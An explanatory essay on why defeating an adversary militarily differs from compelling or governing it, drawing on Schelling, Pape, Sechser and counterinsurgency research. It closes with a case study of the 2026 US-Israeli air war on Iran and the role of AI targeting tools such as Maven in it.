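# Why defeating an adversary's defenses does not guarantee control over it

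## Defeating, compelling and governing an adversary

States have often won military victories without gaining political control. An army wins a military victory when the opposing forces can no longer stop it. Control is the lasting ability to get people in a territory to obey rules and pay taxes, and to contain resistance there. American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq within weeks in 2003, then spent years fighting insurgents who hid among the population.

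Much of the vocabulary for explaining the gap between defeating an adversary and controlling it goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy during the Cold War. A good part of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* concerns what the targets of force have to do before it achieves anything.

A state might destroy its neighbor's air defenses so that its bombers can reach any building in the country. Its aim could be to take a border province, make the neighbor give up a missile program, or replace the neighbor's government. The air campaign up to that point would look much the same for each aim, but the work remaining would differ.

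### Brute force and coercion

Destroying the air defenses was an act of brute force, which means taking or destroying something directly, without needing the other side's consent. Coercion uses threatened harm to influence a choice that the other side still makes. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book, Schelling writes, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." He illustrates this with an arrest. A strong policeman can knock a man out, but then has to carry him to jail. If the policeman instead uses a painful arm hold that eases as long as the man keeps walking, the man will walk there himself.

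Defeating an adversary and compelling it succeed in different ways, just as a jail's success depends on its purpose. A jail meant to keep criminals off the street works better the more of them it holds, while one meant to deter crime works best when it is nearly empty.

Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength, while a threat has to work on what the enemy wants and fears. The side making the threat needs to know what the other side values, and the other side needs to know which behavior will bring the harm on and which will prevent it. Their interests also cannot be entirely opposed, or there would be no bargain to reach. In the example, the attacker can bomb every missile factory it has found, but bombing cannot make the neighbor declare the remaining factories or refrain from rebuilding once the aircraft leave, because somebody in the neighbor's government has to decide to do those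 things.

The same bomb can terrorize some people and be a practical obstacle to others. Schelling notes that during the 1940 raids on London, the bombs were pure violence to ordinary Londoners, meant to make them panic, but to Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. Proof that bombing has hurt a country is therefore weak evidence that it has swayed the country's leaders.

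Schelling called military victory the "price of admission" because, for most of history, an army had to beat the opposing army before it could reach the population behind it. Winning only put the victor in a position to make threats. American troops took Mexico City in 1847, and Washington traded the city for everything it wanted from the war. The trade worked because there was still a Mexican government to make it. In Schelling's view, nuclear weapons allowed a state to devastate a country without first defeating its army. The attacker in the example is in a similar position on a much smaller scale, since it can hurt the neighbor at will but has not yet obtained anything.

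### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from acting. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat, or limited force, meant to make someone act, stop acting or give something up. As Biddle explains in *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military officers, either can use punishment or denial. Punishment hurts what the target values, such as its cities or economy. Denial convinces the target that its military strategy will fail.

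An attacker that wants a province handed over or a program scrapped is attempting compellence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling gives several reasons why this is harder than deterring a neighbor from invading. A deterring state can lay its mines and wait, but a compelling state has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives in, so it must be able to bear that pressure itself. It also has to set a deadline that leaves the neighbor enough time to comply, because without a deadline the neighbor has no reason to comply today. The demand is also less clear, since an order to go back leaves open how far, while an order to stay put does not.

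Giving in to a compellent threat is also humiliating. A government that gives way to a deterrent threat can say that it never meant to attack, and nobody can prove otherwise, but one that pulls out of a province because of bombing has visibly submitted. The Soviet Union could hardly claim in 1962 that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. Schelling saw that a compellent threat could therefore defeat itself. American bombing might increase North Vietnam's desire to cut its support for the guerrillas in the South, but it also made doing so more politically damaging. The political scientist Alexander Downes, whom Biddle cites, argues that powerful states tend to underrate how much a target cares about its reputation, and so offer too little to make up for the damage to it.

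Yielding may also invite the next demand. Someone told to move back a mile or be shot has to believe that the gunman will not then demand a second mile. Assurance is the promise, explicit or implied, that the harm will stop or not come if the target complies. A state trying to deter an adversary demonstrates its assurance every day that it does not shoot, but a state trying to compel one can offer little evidence except its record.

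This is a dilemma because the steps that make a threat more believable can make the assurance less so. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) examines efforts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and argues that coercion often fails because the targets expect punishment even if they comply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that whether an assurance is believable depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. The neighbor in the example can see that nothing protects it any longer. If its rulers dismantle the missiles, the attacker can come back next month for the province, with less to fear than before. If the attacker has announced that it wants a new government, the rulers may have no safe way to comply.

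A government's rulers may not be the people who matter, because changing its behavior can require a shift in who holds power within it. Schelling writes that Japan's surrender in 1945 owed as much to changes in authority within the government as to changes of mind. Hitler could not be coerced, and although some of his generals could, their plot against him failed. Leaders may also be unable to do what is demanded of them. The US government probably did not know in 1965 how much control North Vietnam had over the guerrillas in the South, and Schelling suspected that the North Vietnamese were not sure themselves. Someone also has to survive to comply. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs because the prisoner could not tell them with his throat cut, and the prisoner knows this.

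Compellence can still work. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman cut off their American supplies until they left. The demand was small and definite, the French army could not do without the supplies, and the French government presumably had little reason to expect a second demand. But according to Pauly, strong states prevail only about a third of the time.

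### Governing the people who live there

An attacker that gives up on threats can send in its army. Biddle points out that land forces allow a state to stop seeking the adversary's cooperation. They can seize the province, or remove the government in the capital and install another. This is brute force again, and it may be quick. But a state that removes a government becomes responsible for security, justice and feeding the population until a new governing structure can take over.

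The neighbor's army could be defeated without any cooperation from its people. Changing the government's decision would have required a few of them to understand the demand, believe the assurance and have the authority to act. Governing requires cooperation from nearly everyone, every day. Clerks have to turn up for work, shopkeepers have to pay taxes, and witnesses have to tell the police what they saw. The province is now under occupation, meaning control by a foreign power's forces, and an occupier seldom has enough officials of its own who know the place. It therefore depends on collaboration, meaning the work of local officials, police, firms or informants for an outside power. Governing this way can take more resources than the province is worth.

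Much of governing an occupied country is still coercion. Schelling observed that a well-behaved occupied country may be one where the occupier uses threats so skillfully that it rarely has to carry them out. But the threats now have to reach individuals, and they work only if the harm depends on what each person does. To punish only the person who planted a bomb, the occupier has to know who it was. Otherwise it can only punish the whole street, and residents gain nothing by obeying because the occupier can't assure them that they will be spared.

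### Why insurgency makes information scarce

*Small Wars, Big Data* (Berman, Felter and Shapiro, 2018) opens by comparing one American unit's experience in two wars. In June 1944, the 1st Infantry Division landed in Normandy against German troops in fortified positions, and winning battles was nearly enough to win the war. In June 2004, the same division had its headquarters in one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in Tikrit. It had far better firepower and technology than its attackers, yet more than fifty attacks a day in its area were not unusual, and its soldiers rarely saw who was attacking them. Even with the most advanced surveillance systems, it was hard to confirm whether a given man was a fighter or a civilian.

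In such a war the stronger side can strike almost anyone it can locate, but it needs local civilians to locate the insurgents, because they see strangers arrive and bombs being placed in the road. Shapiro explained on the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *What are Small Wars?* (2020) that insurgents commit as much violence as they can before people start talking to the government, and the government's job is to make people willing to talk. It brings in forces to provide security, does small things for residents, acts on the information it receives, and repeats the cycle until the area is stable.

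Records from Iraq support the central part of this account. Shaver and Shapiro (2016) found that the flow of tips to the American-led coalition fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them. *Wars of None* (Meserole 2018), a review of the book, highlights its finding that mobile phone coverage appeared to reduce insurgent attacks in Iraq because callers could inform easily and anonymously.

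The evidence that small favors win cooperation is weaker. Shapiro told the podcast about an American aid program that funded about 2,600 local projects in Afghanistan. In every fighting season from 2007 onward, places with the program had more violence per person than places without it. Perhaps the projects went to more difficult places, but nobody who approved them had expected this result. Meserole criticizes the book for not adequately explaining why gathering information should work better than mass imprisonment, resettlement or killing.

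Even when the method works, it works only at the scale of a village or valley. A government like Afghanistan's never has enough forces to apply it everywhere at once, and in Shapiro's account local victories do not simply add up to a political outcome. The outcome of the war in Afghanistan depended on whether the leaders of both sides could see a settlement that each preferred to more fighting, so the stronger side still had to change its adversary's mind.

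### Why the weaker side often cares more

The French governed Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, nearly 200,000 French troops could not hold it. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains such reversals by what each side stood to lose. France was occupying the insurgents' country, so for them the war was total. Because they could not invade France, the war was a limited one for the French and had to compete with every other claim on taxes, conscripts and political attention. The longer it lasted, the more people in France questioned its purpose.

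Algeria is Mack's clearest case. French troops destroyed the rebel organization in the city of Algiers, and the rebels never regained the military initiative, but France still abandoned the war within four years. The torture that helped France win the battle provoked opposition at home, though Mack thinks the war's growing burden on the French themselves mattered more.

Mack was mostly explaining wars that the stronger side had lost, so it is hard to say how often the mechanism operates. Exceptions in the article include the Soviet crushing of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack accepts that governments which forbid dissent and hide their losses can hold out longer, but their elites still quarrel over what a war costs. His example was Portugal, which was then fighting to keep its African colonies. In 1974, after Mack had finished the article, a coup in Lisbon brought in a government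 that gave up Portugal's claim that the colonies were part of the nation.

### When brute force is enough

Some aims need no cooperation from the adversary. If the attacker in the example wants only to wreck missile factories whose location it knows, it succeeds once they are destroyed, at least until the neighbor rebuilds them. According to the political scientist Patricia Sullivan in the University of Georgia's *Power play*, driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrowing Saddam Hussein in 2003 were aims of this type, but quelling the violence that followed was not. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* page cites a 2008 article on interventions by major powers. Those with aims that brute force could attain lasted 15 months on average, and 75 percent succeeded. Those with aims that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer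 than half succeeded. Aims that need compliance may also be harder for other reasons, so the need for consent may not explain the whole gap.

One exception is an attacker that wants territory without its inhabitants, and so has no need to govern them. Schelling counted expulsion and extermination among the things that force alone can do.

Artificial intelligence matters here because much of control depends on knowing who did what. Meserole suggested in 2018 that enough cameras, sensors and processing power might let a state do without civilian informants. It is unclear whether knowing more about people would also let a state collect taxes, staff offices and make promises people believe, or would mainly make people easier to find and kill.

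## Threats and bombing campaigns from 1917 to 2001

Political scientists have tried to count how often compellence works. Todd Sechser of the University of Virginia collected 210 episodes for *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit and material, such as leaving a territory or admitting weapons inspectors. Sechser excluded threats against rebel groups, threats between states already at war, and cases in which a state had already seized what it wanted and was only warning the owner not to take it back.

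Sechser records compliance, or how far the target gave in to the demand, separately from compulsion, or how far the challenger got what it wanted by using force. In 1990 the United States threatened war unless Iraq left Kuwait. Iraq refused, and an American-led coalition drove its army out, so Sechser records a failed threat followed by a successful use of force. Iran's release of its American hostages in 1981 counts as neither compliance nor compulsion, because the American threat had lapsed by then.

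Targets complied in full with compellent threats in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent. Two earlier studies of deterrent threats had found success rates of 50 and 59 percent. This fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

Stronger challengers succeeded less often. Challengers with higher military spending than their targets succeeded in 36.2 percent of 163 episodes, while those with lower spending succeeded in 59.6 percent of 47. Nuclear-armed states facing states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 episodes, or 18.2 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for all other challengers.

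These figures do not show that strength makes threats fail. A government that expects to give way to a much stronger state can do so before anyone threatens it, so the episode never enters the data and only the stubborn targets remain. A weak state, meanwhile, is unlikely to threaten a stronger one unless it has a particular reason to expect success. Downes and Glaser make a similar argument about nuclear crises in *Compelling with the Bomb?*. Each side considers the other's power when deciding whether to stay in a crisis, so power no longer predicts who will win among those that stay. They also count only ten compellent threats since 1945 that invoked nuclear weapons, so most of Sechser's 33 episodes were not tests of nuclear threats.

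Selection may not explain the whole pattern. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later checked whether nuclear states had made threats only in the disputes with the highest stakes, and found no sign of this, according to Downes and Glaser. Critics have questioned how Sechser and Fuhrmann measured the stakes.

### Why a weak state may refuse a strong one

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) proposes that strength does contribute to failure. A challenger could win over a target that fears further demands by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser, like Downes, thinks strong states underestimate how much the target values its reputation.

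Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a related model to show how a strong state's threat can fail even when both sides calculate carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker from the earlier example wants its neighbor's border province, which is worth 100 to each side. If they fight, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of taking all of it. The neighbor therefore expects to keep 40 on average, but it would lose 30 by fighting, so war is worth only 10 to it and it would give up as much as 90 to avoid war. A tougher neighbor, which would lose only 10 by fighting, would give up no more than 70. The attacker does not know which kind of neighbor it faces.

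If this dispute is sure to be the last, the weaker neighbor will accept a demand for 90. Now suppose there is an even chance of a second dispute, over another province of the same value. Giving up 90 shows that the neighbor is weak, so the attacker will demand 90 again. The neighbor can then expect to keep 10 now and half of 10 later, or 15 in all. If it fights instead, it can expect 10 from the war, and the attacker will take it for a tough opponent and demand only 70 next time. The neighbor would then keep 30 in a second dispute, which adds half of 30, or 15, and makes fighting worth 25 in all. It will therefore fight over a demand it would otherwise have accepted, unless the attacker lowers its first demand to 80.

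The attacker also has to choose between demanding 70, which either kind of neighbor would accept, and risking a demand of 80, which only the weak kind would accept. If the attacker's losses from war would be 30, the higher demand is the better choice only when the chance of facing a tough neighbor is below one in three. If its losses would be 10, the higher demand is better whenever that chance is below one in two. A state whose losses from war fall can therefore do better on average even though more of its threats fail.

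Sechser's historical example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and he thought Finland would not dare to resist. His negotiators tried to find the Finns' limit by pointing to individual islands on a map and asking whether they might give them up. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union invaded in November, lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers in a little over three months, and took more territory than it had first demanded.

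*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* found some experimental support for the idea that a state's strength makes its assurances less credible. It surveyed American citizens who had read about an imaginary dispute with China. But ordinary citizens' answers about an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of how governments behave in real ones.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain proposed a different explanation in the 2016 book *Cheap Threats*. Chamberlain argues that drones, contractors and allies have made force so easy for the United States to use that threatening it no longer proves Washington cares much about the outcome. In the book's data, American compellent threats worked 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterward. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that this comparison rests on 19 cases, and that reclassifying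 three doubtful successes lowers the Cold War figure to 27 percent. He thinks adversaries have understood American intentions all too well. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Qaddafi knew he faced bombing but not an American occupation. To impose its will, the United States needed long ground operations, which had not become easier as bombing had.

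### What bombing has achieved

Sechser's data leave out wars, when most coercive bombing happens. The best-known study of such bombing is *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the political scientist Robert Pape. He identified 33 campaigns between 1917 and 1991 and divided some of them where the target's situation changed, which gave him 40 cases. He counted 16 as successes, meaning that the target met the attacker's demands before its final defeat.

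For each case, Pape rated how vulnerable the target's civilians and its military strategy were. He rated civilian vulnerability as high if at least 1 percent of the population might die despite the best precautions. He rated military vulnerability as high if the target's leaders could no longer be confident of taking or holding the disputed territory, even with extra military effort.

| | Military vulnerability high | Military vulnerability medium or low |
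|---|---|---|
| **Civilian vulnerability high** | 6 successes in 8 cases | 2 successes in 8 cases |
| **Civilian vulnerability medium or low** | 8 successes in 9 cases | 0 successes in 15 cases |

Coercion succeeded in 82 percent of the cases with high military vulnerability and in 9 percent of the others. Civilian vulnerability made much less difference. Coercion succeeded in 50 percent of the cases where it was high and in 33 percent of the others, and this gap disappears without the four cases involving nuclear threats. Pape concluded that conventional bombing coerces through denial, and that punishment rarely works without nuclear weapons.

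Pape is also doubtful about decapitation, the killing or capture of an adversary's leaders to paralyze or break it. His 40 cases contain little evidence on this, since he regarded the 1991 war against Iraq as the strategy's first real test. In his 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil*, he adds the American bombing of Afghanistan in October 2001. The first month of strikes concentrated on the Taliban's senior leadership but failed to kill Mullah Omar or any other top leader. The Taliban's front lines collapsed only after American aircraft began attacking the troops holding them, in support of an Afghan ground force.

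The article's title describes how Pape thinks denial usually works. If the enemy masses its troops to stop an advancing army, aircraft can destroy them. If it spreads them out to protect them from air attack, the army can defeat them piece by piece. In Bosnia in 1995, American aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb command posts, units and supply bridges while about 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops attacked a Bosnian Serb army half that size. The Serbian leadership then agreed to negotiate.

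Leaders yield to denial when they expect to lose the territory anyway, and Pape accepts that coercing them this way seldom saves the attacker much time or expense compared with fighting on to complete victory. Some leaders do not yield even then. In three of the 40 cases, his theory wrongly predicted that a target in serious military trouble would give in. One was Germany in 1945, which fought on until Allied armies had conquered it.

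Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested similar ideas on attempts to coerce adversaries with air power between 1917 and 1999. According to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), 19 of the 53 attempts (36 percent) succeeded. Horowitz and Reiter counted an attempt as a success if the target gave in to the threat alone or soon after the attacks began. They used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Like Pape, they found that coercion worked better against targets with greater military vulnerability, and that civilian vulnerability had no effect.

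They also found that attackers succeeded less often when they demanded a change of leadership, which rulers may be unable to grant safely. Such demands sometimes work. Sechser lists the removal of the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961 among the successful American threats.

These studies report similar success rates but define success differently. Pape counts Finland in 1940 and Iraq in 1991 as successes because both gave up territory before they were completely defeated. Sechser counts both as failed threats because the challenger had to go to war. Sechser's rate is more useful to a government deciding whether to threaten an adversary, while Pape's is more useful to one already at war.

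### North Vietnam, 1965 to 1972

Between 1965 and 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder to make it end the insurgency in South Vietnam. American aircraft attacked military and industrial targets from the border zone to the outskirts of Hanoi and Haiphong, the North's main cities, but North Vietnam did not comply. In 1972 the United States bombed the North again, in Operations Linebacker I and Linebacker II. This time North Vietnam negotiated, and it signed a peace agreement in January 1973.

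Pape uses the contrast to rule out several explanations. American determination had, if anything, weakened by 1972. The stakes for the two countries and the military targets were much the same. The later bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, so greater punishment cannot explain the change either.

In Pape's account, North Vietnam had changed how it fought. During Rolling Thunder it relied on guerrilla warfare, which bombing the North could do little to stop because guerrillas can choose when to fight and need few outside supplies between attacks. In 1972 it launched a large conventional invasion of the South. An invading army has to gather in large numbers and needs a steady supply of fuel and ammunition, so it is far easier to hurt from the air. American aircraft and South Vietnamese troops together stopped the invasion.

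The comparison is good but imperfect, because American demands had also shrunk. The United States intended Rolling Thunder to end the North's war in the South, but by 1972 it was withdrawing its forces and wanted a cease-fire. North Vietnam may have been more willing to agree partly because it had less to give up.

It is also unclear how much the bombing achieved. Linebacker II, the heavy bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, came just before the agreement and is often credited with it. Sechser objects that North Vietnam had accepted almost identical terms three months earlier, and he cites a 1990 article in which Pape himself wrote that the December raids did not substantially change the terms. If bombing did coerce North Vietnam in 1972, most of the effect probably came before October, from Linebacker I and the failure of the invasion.

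North Vietnam broke the agreement within about two years and conquered the South in 1975. Pape calls the 1972 campaigns a modest success because they halted the North's operations for several years. But North Vietnam had stopped because its army could not advance, and that reason no longer applied once the army could.

### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, a province of Serbia. Strikes on those forces did little to stop the expulsions, which accelerated after the bombing began. NATO then turned to targets deep inside Serbia. After eleven weeks of bombing, the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, gave up control of the province.

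In *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* (2021), Venable and Lukasik, historians who taught at the US Air Force's staff college, attribute much of this result to the attacks inside Serbia. They note that Serbs believed NATO was deliberately hitting civilian as well as military targets. In their view, this convinced Milosevic that NATO was able and willing to destroy the country's infrastructure. They say diplomatic and economic pressure also played a part.

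Pape concedes that Kosovo is the one case in a century in which punishing civilians may have worked, but he thinks Milosevic was more afraid of an invasion. NATO's bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians, few by the standards of earlier campaigns. Attacks on new strategic targets were also becoming less frequent, especially after NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. But preparations for a ground war were becoming obvious. NATO widened supply roads in Albania, placed more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and called up tens of thousands of reserves. On June 8 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin met Milosevic, then told reporters that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace plan was not carried out.

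Neither explanation is fully convincing. Milosevic had already accepted the peace plan on June 3, so Chernomyrdin's remark is better evidence of why Milosevic kept to it than of why he agreed. The low death toll does not rule out punishment, because Milosevic had to consider the damage NATO could still do by bombing power stations and bridges for months more. He quite possibly feared both an invasion and more bombing, in which case the outcome cannot show which threat would have been enough by itself.

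### The case against Pape

Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman, who studied the Kosovo campaign, argue that Pape gives strategic bombing too little credit for reinforcing other kinds of pressure. Venable and Lukasik make a related criticism of his categories. An attack on a power station can disable air defenses and cut off civilians' electricity, so it may be denial and punishment at once. Killing a general could count as decapitation or as an attack on the army. If one bomb has several effects, it is hard to tell which made the adversary yield.

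Venable and Lukasik also object to how strictly Pape defines success. He counts the bombing of Germany as a failure because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin. Yet the historian Adam Tooze found that attacks on the German economy and transport system after September 1944 had devastating and immediate effects on the war effort. Both claims can be true, because the bombing helped the Allies defeat Germany by force but did not make the German government surrender early, which is what Pape set out to measure. Venable and Lukasik acknowledge that he was not writing a manual on how to use air power, but they worry that policymakers read the book as one.

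John Warden, a retired Air Force colonel and the leading advocate of decapitation, objected that many conflicts are about more than territory. Pape's measure of military vulnerability depends on whether the target can take or hold territory, so the meaning of denial is less obvious when the attacker wants the target to abandon a weapons program or change its form of government.

Adversaries have also learned from Iraq's defeat in 1991. Venable and Lukasik point out that few will now mass their forces where American aircraft can find them, and that Yugoslav forces survived in 1999 by hiding, dispersing and using decoys. Pape would reply that scattered troops cannot hold ground against an advancing army. But their scattering helps only an attacker that has an army in place, whether its own or an ally's.

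## The war on Iran in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. AI systems proposed many of the targets. Air campaigns had rarely forced governments to concede, but no attacker in Pape's study could find and strike targets this quickly.

The three countries had already fought for 12 days in June 2025, when American aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites. Afterward Iran did not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspect the damaged sites. American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over the nuclear program when the second war began.

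### From the first strikes to the April ceasefire

The opening strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and many other senior officials and commanders. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. The total, including Israeli strikes, reached about 13,000 targets in the first month. American forces alone had hit more than 13,000 by April 6, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

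On the first day of the war, President Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their rulers (Associated Press, *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’*, 2026). On March 5, he told Axios that he must have a part in choosing Khamenei's successor and that Khamenei's son Mojtaba, the most likely candidate, was unacceptable (*Trump says he must be involved in picking Iran's next leader*, 2026). Three days later, the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the supreme leader, appointed Mojtaba anyway. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's most powerful armed organizations, pledged him full obedience (Bloomberg, *Khamenei’s Son Takes Power in Iran as Trump Downplays Oil Spike*, 2026).

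Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. It also attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran’s capabilities ‘significantly degraded’ but still a threat to Strait of Hormuz*. Most traffic stopped, and oil rose above $100 a barrel.

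In May the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that American forces had destroyed about 90 percent of Iran's more than 8,000 naval mines, but that shipping companies and insurers were still listening to Iran's threats (Army Times, *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says*, 2026). He gave this as one reason why weeks of strikes had not reopened the strait. Iran could close the strait without controlling it by hitting enough ships to make owners fear for their own.

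Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on April 13 the United States began blockading Iranian ports.

### The June memorandum and its collapse

On June 17 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war. Davenport (2026) describes its terms in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Both countries renounced further attacks, and Iran agreed to reopen the strait. The United States promised to lift its sanctions and, until then, to let Iran sell oil. Iran repeated its pledge never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The two governments gave themselves 60 days to settle the other nuclear questions, including whether Iran could go on enriching uranium. Mojtaba Khamenei said he had permitted the signing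 despite having a "different view" of what the text should include.

The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after it was announced. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. It struck again on July 8 after further attacks in the strait, according to the timeline in Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). The two sides have exchanged strikes since then, though less intensely than in March.

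Iran agreed in late August to list its conditions for restoring normal traffic, after a Qatari envoy pressed it to respect freedom of navigation, according to Elwelly and Alashray (2026) in *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz*. By December 4 it had seven conditions, which its top security official called non-negotiable, CBS News reported in *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump was arguing that the blockade was choking Iran's economy and that he needed neither a deal nor more military action.

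Talks were still stalled on December 7, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). A British maritime monitoring service had recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region since December 4 and classed five as attacks. On December 4, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 over the strait, apparently by mistake, after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces.

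### What the United States wanted and what it got

The Trump administration insisted that its aims had never changed. The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) listed four: destroying Iran's missiles and missile factories, destroying its navy, ending its support for armed groups abroad, and ensuring that it never got a nuclear weapon. Vice President JD Vance said on March 2 that whatever happened to the regime was "incidental."

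Trump's appeal to Iranians and his demand for a say in the succession suggest that he also wanted regime change, so the table includes it as an aim. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz became an aim only after the war had closed it.

| Aim | Result by early December 2026 | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's navy | Largely achieved | American forces damaged or destroyed more than 155 vessels |
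| Destroy its missiles and missile industry | Partly achieved | Iran lost many factories but can still fire missiles |
| End its support for armed groups abroad | Partly achieved at best | The Houthis in Yemen began a new offensive in September |
| Ensure that it never gets a nuclear weapon | Not achieved | The bombing damaged the program but did not secure the enriched uranium |
| Change the regime | Not achieved | Khamenei's son succeeded him with the armed forces' support |
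| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Partly achieved | Many escorted ships get through, but attacks continue |

American officials disagreed about how much of Iran's missile force remained. At a hearing in May, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026), Cooper said that the campaign had destroyed 90 percent of Iran's defense industry and that Iran would need years to replace its weapons. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Iran had reportedly recovered most of its missiles and launchers. Cooper rejected reports, described by Medill, that American intelligence had reached a similar conclusion. Both accounts could be partly true, since Iran could have lost its factories but dug out its missiles. It would then still be dangerous, though weaker with each missile it fired.

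Cooper also told the senators that Iran could no longer supply Hamas, Hezbollah or the Houthis. In November, ABC News reported repeated Houthi attacks on Saudi military bases, oil facilities and transport. The attacks do not prove Cooper wrong, because the Houthis may have been using weapons they already had, but cutting off their supplies had not stopped them from fighting.

The nuclear aim depended most on Iran's consent. Boot (2026) points out in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that the campaign failed to secure nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. Aircraft can wreck enrichment plants, but they cannot count or remove the uranium that is left. Iran has to dilute it or hand it over, and let inspectors confirm that it has done so. Without inspections, outsiders also cannot tell how badly the bombing damaged the program.

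Shipping had improved by December, at considerable expense. According to CBS News, CENTCOM said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil out of the Gulf in recent months. That is about 100 days' worth of oil at the prewar rate of roughly 20 million barrels a day. By then the strait had been dangerous for more than nine months, and the escorts would have to continue as long as Iran kept attacking.

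### What AI sped up

In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Air Force officer Patricia Brennan describes how the software worked. Maven drew on many intelligence sources to identify and rank targets. Claude, Anthropic's language model, added a further layer of reasoning within Maven. Lattice, from the arms maker Anduril, combined sensor data. The administration acknowledged in a lawsuit that the military also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, 2026).

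Cooper said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said warnings of Iranian threats now reached pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. The faster warnings probably saved aircraft and crews.

The number of additional targets the United States hit because of AI is harder to estimate. Cooper told the Senate that the campaign followed months of planning, so human planners could have prepared much of the first day's list in advance. Speed would have mattered more for targets that appeared or moved during the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic," meaning they were not on the list beforehand, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026).

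By July the military was running out of targets. Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list "had been mostly exhausted," according to Axios sources that O'Connor cites. Iran still had not given in, and faster software could only have exhausted the list sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders had confused hitting more targets with winning the war.

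AI also did little to increase the supply of weapons. Boot writes that the US Army fired its entire stock of the new Precision Strike Missile. The United States and its partners used more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors in 16 days. Each interceptor cost about $3.4 million, while the most common Iranian attack drone cost about $35,000. Replacing the best American missiles will take years, no matter how quickly AI finds targets.

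### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations, which blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. He adds that, according to former officials, AI systems in the war largely did what they were programmed to do, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so AI's share of the responsibility is still unclear.

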